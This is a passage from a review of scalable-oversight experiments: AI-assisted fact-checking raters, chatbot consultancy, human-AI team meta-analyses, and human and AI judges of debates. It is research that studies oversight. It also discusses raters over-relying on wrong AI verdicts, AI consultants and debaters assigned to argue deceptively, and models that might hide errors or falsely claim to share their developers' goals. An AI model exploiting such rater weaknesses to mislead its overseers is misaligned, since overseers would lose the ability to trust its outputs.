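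If developers trained a model on the combined ratings, a false sentence that the checker accepts in nearly every run would count as accurate, even if a person could easily have spotted the error. Checking a random sample of the confident verdicts would at least show how common such errors are.

### Forms of help on the hard sentences

The 280 sentences are a severe test of assistance because the checker is less accurate on them than the people it is supposed to help. Its verdict was right on about 169 of them. In a second wave of experiments, Jain and colleagues compared unaided raters with raters who received one of nine forms of help. Each group had about 72 raters, and no one was in more than one group.

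| Help | All 280 sentences | Checker's verdict right | Checker's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Two reports arguing for opposite verdicts | 64.9% | no significant change | no significant change |

The 45% is an estimate from the other two figures in its row. The six-point gain from evidence is based on an unaided accuracy of 67.3%, which appears repeatedly in the appendix and fits the split between right and wrong verdicts. A caption in the paper gives 69.3%, which doesn't fit that split and would make the gain four points.

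Evidence was the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. It also came closest to what a developer would want, because it helped raters when the checker was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Verdicts with reasons helped more when they were right but lowered accuracy by about 16 points when they were wrong, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. Raters over-relied on the assistant even though Jain and colleagues had warned them in several places that it could be mistaken and had labelled its verdicts as predictions.

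The statistical case that evidence helps is moderate. The p-value was 0.023, so a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time if evidence had no effect. But the researchers tested nine forms of help. If none of them had worked and the tests had been independent, there would still have been about a 19% chance of at least one p-value this low. Si and colleagues and Kim and colleagues found similar results, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

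Some of the benefit came from the selection of quotations, since raters who saw only the raw search results were no more accurate than unaided raters. The evidence may be good even when the verdict is wrong, because the checker may have found the right page and misread it. A rater who sees only the quotation can then read it correctly. The 64.0% therefore measures how raters cope when the checker reasons badly, but Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate these cases from ones in which the evidence itself was misleading. An AI that selected quotations to support a false sentence would be a much harder test.

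The opposing reports were a single-turn debate. Raters did not over-rely on the reports, but did not benefit from them either, and may have ignored them. Raters had twice as much text to read as with any other form of help, and the researchers had not trained the checker to argue both sides. The result is therefore weak evidence about debates in which trained debaters answer each other over several turns.

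In a further test, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. Unaided raters' accuracy on the sentences the checker had got wrong rose from 61.4% to 67.1%, but raters who saw verdicts with reasons over-relied on them as much as before. The advantage of evidence over no help shrank to 3.5 points and was no longer significant, perhaps because evidence helped less when raters were already trying harder.

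Every form of help also made raters slower. Explanations had saved time in Si and colleagues' experiment only in comparison with reading ten paragraphs.

### Practice and the 91.3% result

Jain and colleagues' main result is that routing and evidence together were 91.3% accurate across all 1,918 sentences, compared with 89.3% for routing with unaided raters. For this result, they reran the evidence condition with more raters, so that each sentence had enough ratings for a majority vote. On the 280 hard sentences, individual raters were right 75.1% of the time in this run, and the majority vote was right 84.5% of the time.

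The unaided ratings behind the 89.3% date from the first wave, when the raters were new to the task. The ratings with evidence came after the second wave, and anyone who had taken part earlier could join. The two-point gain, about 38 sentences, may therefore reflect practice as well as evidence.

A third wave makes a fairer comparison possible, because the researchers collected ratings with and without help at the same time. All the figures in this table are for the whole set, with people rating only the 280 sentences:

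| Who rated the 280 hard sentences | When | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI checker | – | 87.7% |
| Unaided raters | First wave | 89.3% |
| Raters with evidence | After the second wave | 91.3% |
| Unaided raters | Third wave | 90.3% |
| Raters with evidence | Third wave | 90.5% |
| Raters with evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | Third wave | 88.9% |

In the third wave, evidence added 0.2 points, or about four sentences, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Unaided raters' individual accuracy on the hard sentences had risen from 67.3% in the second wave to 74.1%. That nearly matched the 75.1% individual accuracy of the raters who had produced the 91.3% result with evidence. Jain and colleagues concede that practice may have contributed to that result.

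Much of the two-point gain probably came from better raters, but the exact share is uncertain. Each sentence in the third wave received fewer ratings, about 3.6 on average, and a majority vote is usually less accurate with fewer votes. This would lower the third-wave figures both with and without evidence, so it may explain why neither reached 91.3%, but not why they are so close to each other.

It is also unclear how much the raters learned. Some had practised on other teams' fact-checking tasks, and weaker raters may have stopped taking part, which would raise the average without anyone improving. The first wave's majority-vote accuracy on the whole set is 80.6% in the main text but 84.7% in the appendix. The third wave's was 85.8%, so the improvement was either about five points or about one. Individual raters' accuracy on the whole set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%.

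The routing result is better supported. Routing to unaided raters beat the checker in both the first and third waves, by 1.6 and 2.6 points. Assistance alone did not produce complementarity, because people who rated every sentence were less accurate than the checker, even with help. This agrees with a meta-analysis of human-AI teams, cited by Jain and colleagues, which found that people had more difficulty adding value when the AI was better than they were. Routing avoids this problem by finding the cases where people are still better.

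In the third wave, practised raters who saw the checker's full display, with its verdicts and confidence, were right on 70.0% of the hard sentences, compared with 74.1% for those without help. The same display had not significantly changed overall accuracy in the second wave. One likely reason for the difference is that better raters had less to gain from the checker's right verdicts and more to lose from its wrong ones. The checker was still right on only 60.5% of these sentences, so raters were deferring to an assistant that was now almost 14 points less accurate than raters working alone.

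To recover the benefit of assistance, Jain and colleagues varied the confidence threshold for each form of help and tried giving raters different help at different levels of confidence, but neither clearly beat routing items to unaided raters. Developers who hire the same raters for months would have to keep comparing assisted with unaided ratings, because an assistant that helps raters at first may later make their ratings worse.

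## Experiments in which raters question the model

In the fact-checking experiments, the researchers decided what help each rater saw. Raters who can question the assistant can follow up on anything that looks doubtful, but they have to know what to ask. In the best-known test, people who talked with an unreliable chatbot were about ten points more accurate than the chatbot alone, and 18 to 28 points more accurate than people without it. Later experiments found that people using a chatbot were no more accurate than the chatbot alone, and a reanalysis of the original conversations suggests that skilled questioning produced only part of the first result.

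### Exam questions and unread stories

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, 2022) hired people to answer multiple-choice questions with the help of an Anthropic chatbot. They based the experiment on sandwiching, Ajeya Cotra's proposed design in which the model is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts. Bridgers described the same design for Google DeepMind's fact-checking study. Bowman and colleagues used an answer key in place of experts, and participants could talk to the model but not retrain it.

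One set of questions, MMLU, comes largely from practice exams at school, university and professional level. The other, QuALITY, asks about stories of around 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had five minutes, so they could search a story but not read it all. Because the chatbot tended to stick to its earlier mistakes, participants could press a button to clear its memory of the conversation. After answering each question and stating their confidence, they saw the correct answer.

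| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Chatbot alone, one direct answer | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Chatbot alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with chatbot | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Vote of four people with chatbot | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

In the best prompting method, the chatbot wrote out its reasoning 20 times, and a reward model chose which version to use for the answer. The vote gave more weight to confident participants. Each human score is based on 100 questions and four people, so it could be off by several points, but chance is unlikely to explain a ten-point lead on both question sets.

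Five people had worked on each set. Bowman and colleagues dropped one from each group because these two scored 84% and 89% without help, far above the chatbot, and sandwiching requires participants who know less than the model. But the two also had the least to gain from assistance, and both did better alone than the average assisted participant.

Participants came to trust the chatbot on single facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. One exam question concerned a deed that allowed only houses on plots of at least two acres. A participant asked the chatbot to define the legal terms among the possible answers, then asked which one fit the deed. The participant then cleared the chatbot's memory and asked it the whole question. The chatbot correctly answered "negative covenant" both times.

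With the stories, participants asked the chatbot for exact quotations and searched the text to verify them. This made its help similar to the evidence-only help that did best in the fact-checking experiments. But the chatbot readily accepted corrections, including mistaken ones, so a participant who had talked it into a wrong answer could take its agreement as confirmation.

The chatbot also made people more confident. On MMLU, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, slightly more than their accuracy justified. The four participants' combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 questions, but it was right on only 81% of these. The group was therefore almost certain about roughly 16 of its 22 errors on MMLU, and about 11 of its 14 errors on QuALITY. A developer who rechecked only the answers the group was unsure of would have missed most of the errors.

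### Longer conversations and worse answers

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, some of whom also built FindTheFlaws, reanalysed the conversations from this experiment in *Confirmation bias* (2025). On MMLU, participants sent the chatbot an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. Each extra message was associated with about 7% lower odds of a correct answer, and participants did best on questions where they sent no messages. They also did worse when they cleared the chatbot's memory at least once, although they had recommended doing so. The pattern was stronger in a replication that Bowman's team ran with a better model, where the averages were 3.6 and 5.8 messages.

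Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants answered the questions they knew and deferred to the chatbot on the rest. A rough calculation shows how well this strategy could work. MMLU questions have four options, so if people working alone knew some answers and guessed the others, they must have known about 43% to score 57.2%. If they kept those answers and accepted the chatbot's on the other 57%, and the chatbot was right on 57.2% of these, as it was overall, they would score about 76%, almost exactly what participants scored with the chatbot. The close match is partly luck, since questions that people find hard are probably harder for the chatbot too, and people are not always right about what they know. But a person and a chatbot together can evidently score much higher than either alone without anyone finding a flaw in what the chatbot wrote.

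This kind of complementarity disappears as models improve. Once the chatbot correctly answers every question that participants can answer from their own knowledge, they do no better by keeping their own answers than by accepting all of the chatbot's. Its remaining errors are all on questions that participants can't answer themselves, so they could catch those errors only by checking the chatbot's answers.

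Long conversations may also be linked to wrong answers because hard questions lead to both. The transcripts do not show what participants would have answered if they had stopped earlier, so questioning may still have helped. On QuALITY, conversation length was unrelated to accuracy, and participants who had not read a story could hardly have known the answer in advance. The gain on QuALITY is therefore better evidence that questioning works, at least when the rater can check the chatbot's claims against a text.

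### Questions that participants could not answer themselves

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which prior knowledge would help little. They recruited 192 people online and gave each four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban. The chatbot had answered exactly three of each participant's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly, so a participant who accepted all its direct answers would score 75%.

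The chatbot was GPT-3.5, although one passage of the preprint names GPT-4. The preprint's method section and the version published by the AAAI conference, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues' *Confirmation Bias* (2026), both give GPT-3.5. Participants could not search the web. They knew that the chatbot was usually but not always right, and they had read advice based on what Bowman's participants found useful, such as asking about specific facts first and clearing the chatbot's memory to cross-examine it.

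Participants were right 55% of the time before they talked to the chatbot and 71% afterwards. The chatbot's 75% was significantly higher, so the conversations helped people but did not produce complementarity. The researchers counted 72 cases in which someone answered correctly although the chatbot's direct answer was wrong, and the other figures follow approximately from the overall accuracy:

| Chatbot's direct answer | Answers | Participants right |
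|---|---|---|
| Right | 576 | about 473 (82%) |
| Wrong | 192 | 72 (38%) |
| All | 768 | about 545 (71%) |

Participants gave up roughly 100 correct answers and gained 72. Only 40 of the 72 came from catching an error through questioning, either by getting the chatbot to contradict itself or by working out the answer after approaching the question in several ways. Those 40 were about a fifth of the chatbot's wrong answers. In another 20 cases, the chatbot happened to give the correct answer during the conversation. In the other 12, the participant had clicked the wrong option, had learned nothing useful, or had some other source of knowledge.

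Contradictions also helped people reject wrong explanations in the experiments by Si and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues. Recchia and colleagues warn that this clue may not last. A model that held a false belief consistently or hid its errors well would not contradict itself.

Half of the participants also read two arguments by GPT-3.5, one for each answer, before they began their conversation. They were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, which was not a statistically significant difference. But they were clearly more accurate on the questions the chatbot got wrong. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. The result agrees with Si and colleagues' finding that arguments for both sides reduce over-reliance, although in that experiment people also became less accurate when the AI was right. Recchia and colleagues found no clear loss of this kind.

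The arguments worsened people's calibration, meaning how well their stated probabilities matched the truth. The average Brier score, which penalises confident wrong answers most heavily, was 0.376 with the arguments and 0.329 without, where lower is better. Recchia and colleagues point out that people without the arguments usually deferred to the chatbot with high confidence, which works well when it is right three times out of four. The same habit would have worsened their scores with a less accurate chatbot.

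The researchers also tested whether a model could copy participants' questioning. They showed GPT-3.5 one of a participant's conversations and told it to imitate that strategy on 72 new questions, where its usual accuracy was 75%. They had promised participants a reward for any strategy that raised accuracy by ten points. The best strategy reached 84.9%, though the top result from so many attempts will look good partly by luck. It came from a participant whose long exchanges had prompted the chatbot to reconsider its first answer. Recchia and colleagues compare this to telling a model to reason step by step, which can improve its answers without making anyone better at judging them.

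### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

The typical seven minutes per question with a chatbot may be too little to check a legal or medical claim. Recchia and colleagues therefore gave 106 freelancers 48 questions on similar subjects to answer over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Participants first estimated the probability of each answer without help. They then read GPT-4's answer and reasons and gave a second estimate. Finally, they researched the question without AI and gave a third. This is open consultancy, because GPT-4 argued for its own answer. That answer was right on 75% of the questions.

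Half of the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 wrote to help them check its answer. For a translation of "I could do nothing but cry" into Lojban, for instance, GPT-4 suggested looking up the exact meaning of the verb in each option. The questions did not improve accuracy, as participants who had them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without. Neither group beat GPT-4's 75%.

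Domain experts examined the suggestions for the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong. They thought that only 39% of the suggestions would probably lead a non-expert towards the right answer, and only 55% of those that GPT-4 had marked as high priority. A model that gets a point of law wrong may also fail to identify which part of its answer most needs checking.

In the first of two rounds of the study, the suggestions made participants slightly but significantly less accurate. The difference disappeared in the smaller second round, in which participants earned $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues think some people may have worked through the suggestions mechanically instead of thinking for themselves.

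Most worryingly, research made both groups more confident in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong. Participants often explained that they had found nothing that specifically contradicted the AI. One, faced with a legal question that was too hard, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. A related tendency, automation bias, is to assume that a machine's answer is correct and pay too little attention to evidence against it. Automation bias could lead a rater to adopt GPT-4's answer, and confirmation bias could then affect what the rater searches for and how they read the results. Giving raters more time is an obvious way to reduce over-reliance, but confirmation bias can lead them to use that time to find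 more support for the wrong answer.

Even an unbiased rater will sometimes become more confident in a wrong answer, because they may search and find nothing against it. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time, and raters who research its answers find a contradiction for 40% of the wrong ones and, misleadingly, for 10% of the right ones. A rater who finds no contradiction should become 82% confident, and one who finds a contradiction should drop to 43%. Average confidence in wrong answers should therefore fall from 75% to about 66%. In the experiment it rose, so participants must have missed contradictions or given too much weight to whatever seemed to agree with GPT-4.

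That need not be bias, because a lay reader may misunderstand a page about hearsay or surgery. The best way to tell the two apart would be to have comparable people research the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answer. The researchers recruited ten people to work this way, and they were right 73% of the time, about the same as everyone else. But their scores varied much more. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants who had seen GPT-4's answers, and another two scored 50% and 58%. Most people who had seen the answers scored close to the 75% they would have got by accepting every one.

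GPT-4 seems to have pulled weak and strong raters towards its own level, though ten people are too few to prove it. This would be bad for training data even if average accuracy stayed the same, because mistakes that raters share do not cancel out.

One possible remedy is to hide the AI's answer until raters have formed their own view, much as Tufano and colleagues suggested for code review. The freelancers recorded estimates before they saw GPT-4's answer, but on questions this hard those estimates averaged close to even odds, so they had no firm opinion to defend. Hiding the answer may also be impossible, since raters can often guess what a model would say. Recchia and colleagues give the example of someone judging whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it claims to share its developers' goals. That person may be inclined to believe the model because it is usually right about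 other things.

Recchia and colleagues argue that new forms of assistance should have to beat open consultancy. Many debate experiments use a consultant that is wrong half the time as the comparison, so accepting its answers is no better than guessing. A consultant that is right 75% of the time is much harder to improve on. The researchers knew of no published test in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a leading model as the consultant.

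### When a team beats its better member

The disappointing results are typical of experiments that combine people with AI. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Teams of people and AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself (g = −0.23).

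Teams beat their better member mainly when that member was the human. In experiments where people were more accurate than the AI, adding the AI improved on the people's performance (g = 0.46). Where the AI was more accurate, adding people made its performance worse (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, in which participants used the same interface for different tasks and the AI was right 73% of the time. The results of those experiments are in the first two rows of this table, followed by the ones from this section:

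| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Bird photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Law, medicine and Lojban, with GPT-3.5 | 55% | 75% | 71% |
| MMLU, with best prompting method | 57% | 66% | 75% |
| QuALITY, with best prompting method | 49% | 67% | 77% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task also judge better when to trust the AI. The participants who questioned GPT-3.5 fit this pattern almost perfectly, and their results were very close to those for hotel reviews. Bowman's participants are an exception because they gained from a chatbot more accurate than they were. On MMLU, they probably knew some things the chatbot did not, and on QuALITY, they could check its claims against the story.

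Teams did worse than their better member when they had to choose between a fixed set of options, as raters do (g = −0.27). When they had to create something, such as a text or an image, the estimate was positive (g = 0.19) but too uncertain to rule out no gain. Whether the AI explained its answers or stated its confidence made no significant difference on average. That average could hide the effect seen in fact-checking, where explanations helped when the AI was right and did harm when it was wrong.

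In more than 95% of the cases, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the task in advance between the AI and people. Their combined result was positive but far from statistically significant. It is consistent with Jain and colleagues' finding that people added most when they judged only the sentences the AI was unsure about. Results varied greatly across all the experiments, and most used systems much weaker than current ones, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular form of assistance. But as models improve, raters will outperform them on fewer tasks.

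Raters might do better if they could learn when to trust the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which people saw the correct answer after each case. When people had both AI explanations and this feedback, human–AI teams tended to outperform their better member working alone (g = 0.30), though the estimate was uncertain. With explanations but no feedback, teams did clearly worse than their better member (g = −0.31). No experiment varied only the feedback, so other differences between the experiments could explain these results.

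Feedback might help explain why Bowman's participants succeeded and Recchia's did not, since only Bowman's saw the correct answers as they worked. However, the accuracy of Bowman's assisted participants rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of their work, so if they learned from the feedback, they did so early on.

Raters who produce training data could not be told whether the answers they are grading are right, because nobody yet knows. They could practise beforehand on questions with known answers, as Bowman and colleagues planned to have participants do in later studies. But if developers then trained a model on these raters' judgements, the model could start making different kinds of errors, and a rule such as "trust the facts, check the arithmetic" might stop working without the raters noticing.

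## Human judges who watch two AIs argue

A person who questions a single chatbot, a setup called consultancy, has to guess what it left out. In a debate, a second model can win by pointing out the omission. Experiments with human judges partly support this idea. Debate helped judges who could not read the source text, but not those who could. On scientific claims, judges gained less and still made many mistakes. In every experiment where debate beat consultancy, the researchers had told the consultant to argue for the wrong answer about half the time, and critics doubt that this is a fair comparison.

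### Written arguments beside the story

The earliest experiments used human writers in place of AI debaters. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used questions about 5,000-word stories from QuALITY, a collection that Bowman and colleagues later used with a chatbot. For each question, writers argued for the correct answer and for a tempting wrong one in up to 500 characters each, and attached one to three short quotations. They earned $0.10 when a judge chose a correct answer they had defended and $0.50 when a judge chose a wrong one, which encouraged them to make the wrong answers convincing.

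The 194 judges were crowdworkers who had 90 seconds with each story. They saw the story alone, the story with quotations, or the story with both quotations and arguments. About half of the questions had wrong answers that had passed two separate tests of how tempting they were. On these questions, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the quotations, and 71.7% with both the quotations and the arguments. Accuracy followed the same order on the remaining questions.

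So quotations helped but arguments did not, much as in the fact-checking experiments. In a survey, 21 of 91 judges reported ignoring the arguments, some after finding them misleading. Longer arguments were also slightly more persuasive, which a model trained to win could exploit. Ten extra words made judges about 1.2 points more likely to choose an argument's answer, and each extra quotation added 4.2 points.

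Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments had failed because neither writer responded to the other, so they added rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). One question asked what mattered most to an alien ship that had trapped its passengers. The correct answer was delivering them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one was delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. The writer defending the wrong answer quoted the same line about the ship's masters as the opponent, and suggested that the masters were probably bounty hunters. The rebuttal pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters, and quoted the ship explaining that its masters only wanted to question and examine the passengers.

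The judges were the better half of 32 freelancers who had done a trial. They had up to five minutes for each judgement and could abstain. Without arguments, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.1%. With arguments, they were right 72.8% of the time and wrong 20.4%, and rebuttals changed these figures by less than a percentage point. The differences were not statistically significant, and the extra wrong answers disappeared when the researchers encouraged judges to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure. The arguments probably added little because every judge already had the story and the quotations. Poor writing is a less likely explanation, since two people rated a sample of the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average.

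### Judges who cannot read the story

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, hid the story from the judges and found a clear benefit from debate. They also used QuALITY, but only questions that most annotators had got wrong after 45 seconds with the story and all had got right without a time limit. They paired each correct answer with the wrong answer that careful readers had most often considered the best decoy. These questions are therefore a reasonable stand-in for convincing but flawed outputs.

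The 19 participants were mostly members of New York University's debate team, and they served as both debaters and judges. In each turn, a debater could write 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotations that the interface marked as genuine. After each round, the judge could ask questions, stated how likely each answer was, and either stopped or paid a small penalty to continue. In consultancy, the judge talked to one expert, whom the researchers had assigned to the right or the wrong answer at random and who could write twice as much per round. The researchers ran both formats with human experts and with GPT-4, always with human judges:

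| | Sessions | Judge right | Average rounds | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

With human experts, judges were ten points more accurate in debate than in consultancy (p = 0.04), and they needed to see only 3.5% of the story on average. The highest accuracy anyone could expect was about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had doubtful answers. The p-value was calculated as if the sessions were independent, although the same few people took part in many of them. Consultancy sessions also began about four months after the debates, so the two formats had different mixes of participants. Judges learned the correct answer after each session, as Bowman and colleagues' participants had.

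The score in the last column combines the judge's confidence in the right answer with the penalty for extra rounds. A judge who stated 50% confidence and stopped at once would have scored −1, better than the average in every format except human debate. Judges in the other formats were right far more often than chance, but they lost more points through long sessions and confident mistakes than they gained. Even after human debates, judges who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time.

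GPT-4 quoted less than half as much as the human experts and often repeated quotations it had already used. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when the GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer and only 74% when it defended the right one. Human consultants who defended the wrong answer persuaded the judge 40% of the time. Michael and colleagues therefore expect debate to become more useful as models become more persuasive. When skilled people replaced GPT-4, judges' accuracy rose from 78% to 84% in debate and fell from 80% to 74% in consultancy, although neither change is statistically significant on its own.

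The judges made about two dozen mistakes in each of the human formats, and these suggest why an opponent helps. A mistake could have several causes. In 52% of the consultancy mistakes, the judge failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent can quote a passage that a debater tries to hide. The most common problem in the debates, at 46% of mistakes, was that the honest debater had not used important evidence. In 33%, the judge stopped after a single round or immediately after changing sides, which an extra compulsory round would prevent. In 29%, the dishonest debater had appealed to a false intuition of the judge's, and more rounds may not help with that. Michael and colleagues also acknowledged that their dishonest debaters may not have found the strongest strategies.

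*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) kept the story hidden from the judges but used language models as debaters and optimised them to be persuasive. The researchers also swapped the two debaters' answers so that a judge's preference for the debater in a certain position would not distort the result. According to Carro and colleagues, these debates helped human judges substantially and also helped weaker AI judges, and making the debaters more persuasive increased the benefit. In consultancy, by contrast, Recchia and colleagues report that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and so became less accurate.

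This fits the pattern Michael and colleagues saw with people. A more persuasive consultant is better at defending both right and wrong answers, but in debate the opponent becomes more persuasive too. If the true side is easier to defend, the extra skill helps it more. The result covers models as persuasive as these were in 2024, and a model trained for much longer to win could find dishonest strategies that they did not.

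### Judges who already have an opinion

The stories were fiction, so judges began with no view about the right answer, but raters often have one. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people from a pool of 650. Half of the recruits had mainstream views on COVID-19 and half had sceptical ones. The recruits judged 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific articles. People with mainstream views can still get such claims wrong. For example, a firm believer in masks may reject the true claim that homemade cloth masks block bacterial and viral aerosols less well than surgical ones.

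GPT-4o played both debaters or a single consultant, and in both roles it had reference documents to cite. Each session lasted three rounds, in which the judge could ask questions. The researchers collected 448 sessions of each kind:

| Judges | Debate, before → after | Consultancy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
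| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Rahman and colleagues summarise this as a 10% advantage for debate, and a 15.2% improvement for people with mainstream views. These figures are the percentage-point gaps between final accuracy after debate and after consultancy. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. About half of the 15-point gap for mainstream judges arose because consultancy lowered their accuracy. Among sceptics, the gap was 4.7 points and could be due to chance (p = 0.2). The 896 sessions came from only 68 people, so they carry less information than 896 independent judgements would.

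Consultancy barely changed overall accuracy because its effects cancelled out. In the 218 sessions where the consultant defended the truth, judges' accuracy rose from 62% to 84%. In the 230 where it defended a falsehood, accuracy fell from 61% to 37%. Among judges who started with the right answer, 60% of mainstream judges gave it up when the consultant argued against it, compared with 39% of sceptics.

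Judges' confidence was also more realistic after debate, with an average Brier score of 0.231, compared with 0.335 after consultancy. On the usual scale, someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, which is better than the judges scored after consultancy.

### Judges chosen for their false beliefs

Carro and colleagues ran the largest human experiment, with 507 people, and tested debate without a hidden text. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated specific claims about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft, 3D-printed organs and images of black holes. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. Participants knew little about the subjects and could not look anything up, and each judged only one debate.

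In one debate, the true claim was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market. The false claim was that the government had only funded research into such flights and later given up on them as unviable. The researchers required each debater to argue from a general view that matched its claim, so the dishonest debater also had to maintain that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The honest debater cited Concorde, a supersonic airliner that entered service in 1976. The dishonest debater replied that a government cannot ban something that does not functionally exist. Requiring these general views stopped the debaters from drifting towards the same position, but it probably made the false claim easier to refute than a lie the debater could choose freely.

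Before the debate, participants chose between the true and the false general view, and then between the two specific claims. The researchers wanted about half of them to hold the false general view, so they randomly discarded some responses from any group that was too large. In the main debate condition, 47 people held the true view and 45 the false one, compared with 48 and 32 in consultancy.

| Condition | People | Right before | Right after | Changed from right to wrong | Changed from wrong to right |
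|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 4 | 19 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 18 | 16 |

The debate group improved significantly (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests), since almost five times as many people corrected a mistake as made a new one. But the group started below chance, which left more room to improve. People with the false general view picked the right specific claim only 20% of the time before the debate and 44.4% after it, which is still worse than guessing. Part of this improvement may reflect doubt rather than understanding, because people who became unsure and guessed would also have moved from 20% towards 50%. Guessing wouldn't explain the rise from 61.7% to 70.2% among those with the true general view, since it would have lowered their accuracy, but that rise amounts to only four people.

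The final 57.6% is also hard to distinguish from chance. With 92 judges, the 95% interval runs from about 48% to 68%.

It is less clear that debate beat consultancy. Carro and colleagues found a significant change within one group but not the other, which does not establish that the two changes differ. Among single-judge formats for people, the direct comparison they report is between two versions of debate. A rough calculation from their figures gives a nine-point gap in final accuracy with a standard error of about eight, which is not significant. The groups' gains differ by 19 points with a standard error of about nine (p ≈ 0.03 before any correction for multiple tests). That is some evidence for debate, but the groups differed in both accuracy and beliefs before they read anything.

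In another version, 89 people read a debate on one claim and then answered a question about a related claim on the same topic. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% before the debate to 58.4% after, but the gain was not statistically significant. This version tested whether debate teaches people about the topic as a whole, but it was too small to tell.

The highest accuracy for human judges is 65.3%, from weighted voting. The researchers calculated these votes from individual answers. They formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate, in the main condition or two other conditions, and gave more weight to confident members. The groups' weighted answers were right 45.8% of the time before the debate. With ordinary majority voting, accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%, so after the debate weighting produced the right answer in 47 groups instead of 45.

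The average also combines very different results. Weighted votes were right 86.1% of the time in groups where most members had held the true general view, but 44.4% of the time in groups where most members shared the error. In a separate condition, people discussed the debate in small groups for three to ten minutes. This did not improve their accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%, but their average confidence rose from 66% to 71%.

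Confidence is still useful for filtering judgements in debate. In the pooled debate data, 75% of judgements made with at least 85% confidence were right, compared with 61% overall, but only about 28% of judgements were that confident. In consultancy, average confidence rose from 57% to 73% while accuracy fell slightly, so confidence is a poor guide to accuracy there.

### The same debates with AI judges

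Carro and colleagues also gave their debates to AI judges, and the results varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from about 85% to 79% after it read a debate, and from 84% to 77% with consultancy. GPT-5.2 improved significantly with debate, from 85% to 90%, while three small open models all got worse. Gemma-3-4B fell the most, from 72% to 48%. The order of the arguments had a large effect on this model, which chose the true claim 68% of the time when the argument for it came first and 27% when it came second.

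The researchers then instructed some AI judges to hold either the true or the false general view, to imitate the human participants. Debate pushed Claude Sonnet 4 further towards its assigned view. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with the true view and fell from 13% to 8% with the false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the clearest exception, improving from 4% to 20% with the false view. The human participants with false views had improved much more. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The AI judges probably knew the facts already, and their errors came largely from an instruction to believe something false.

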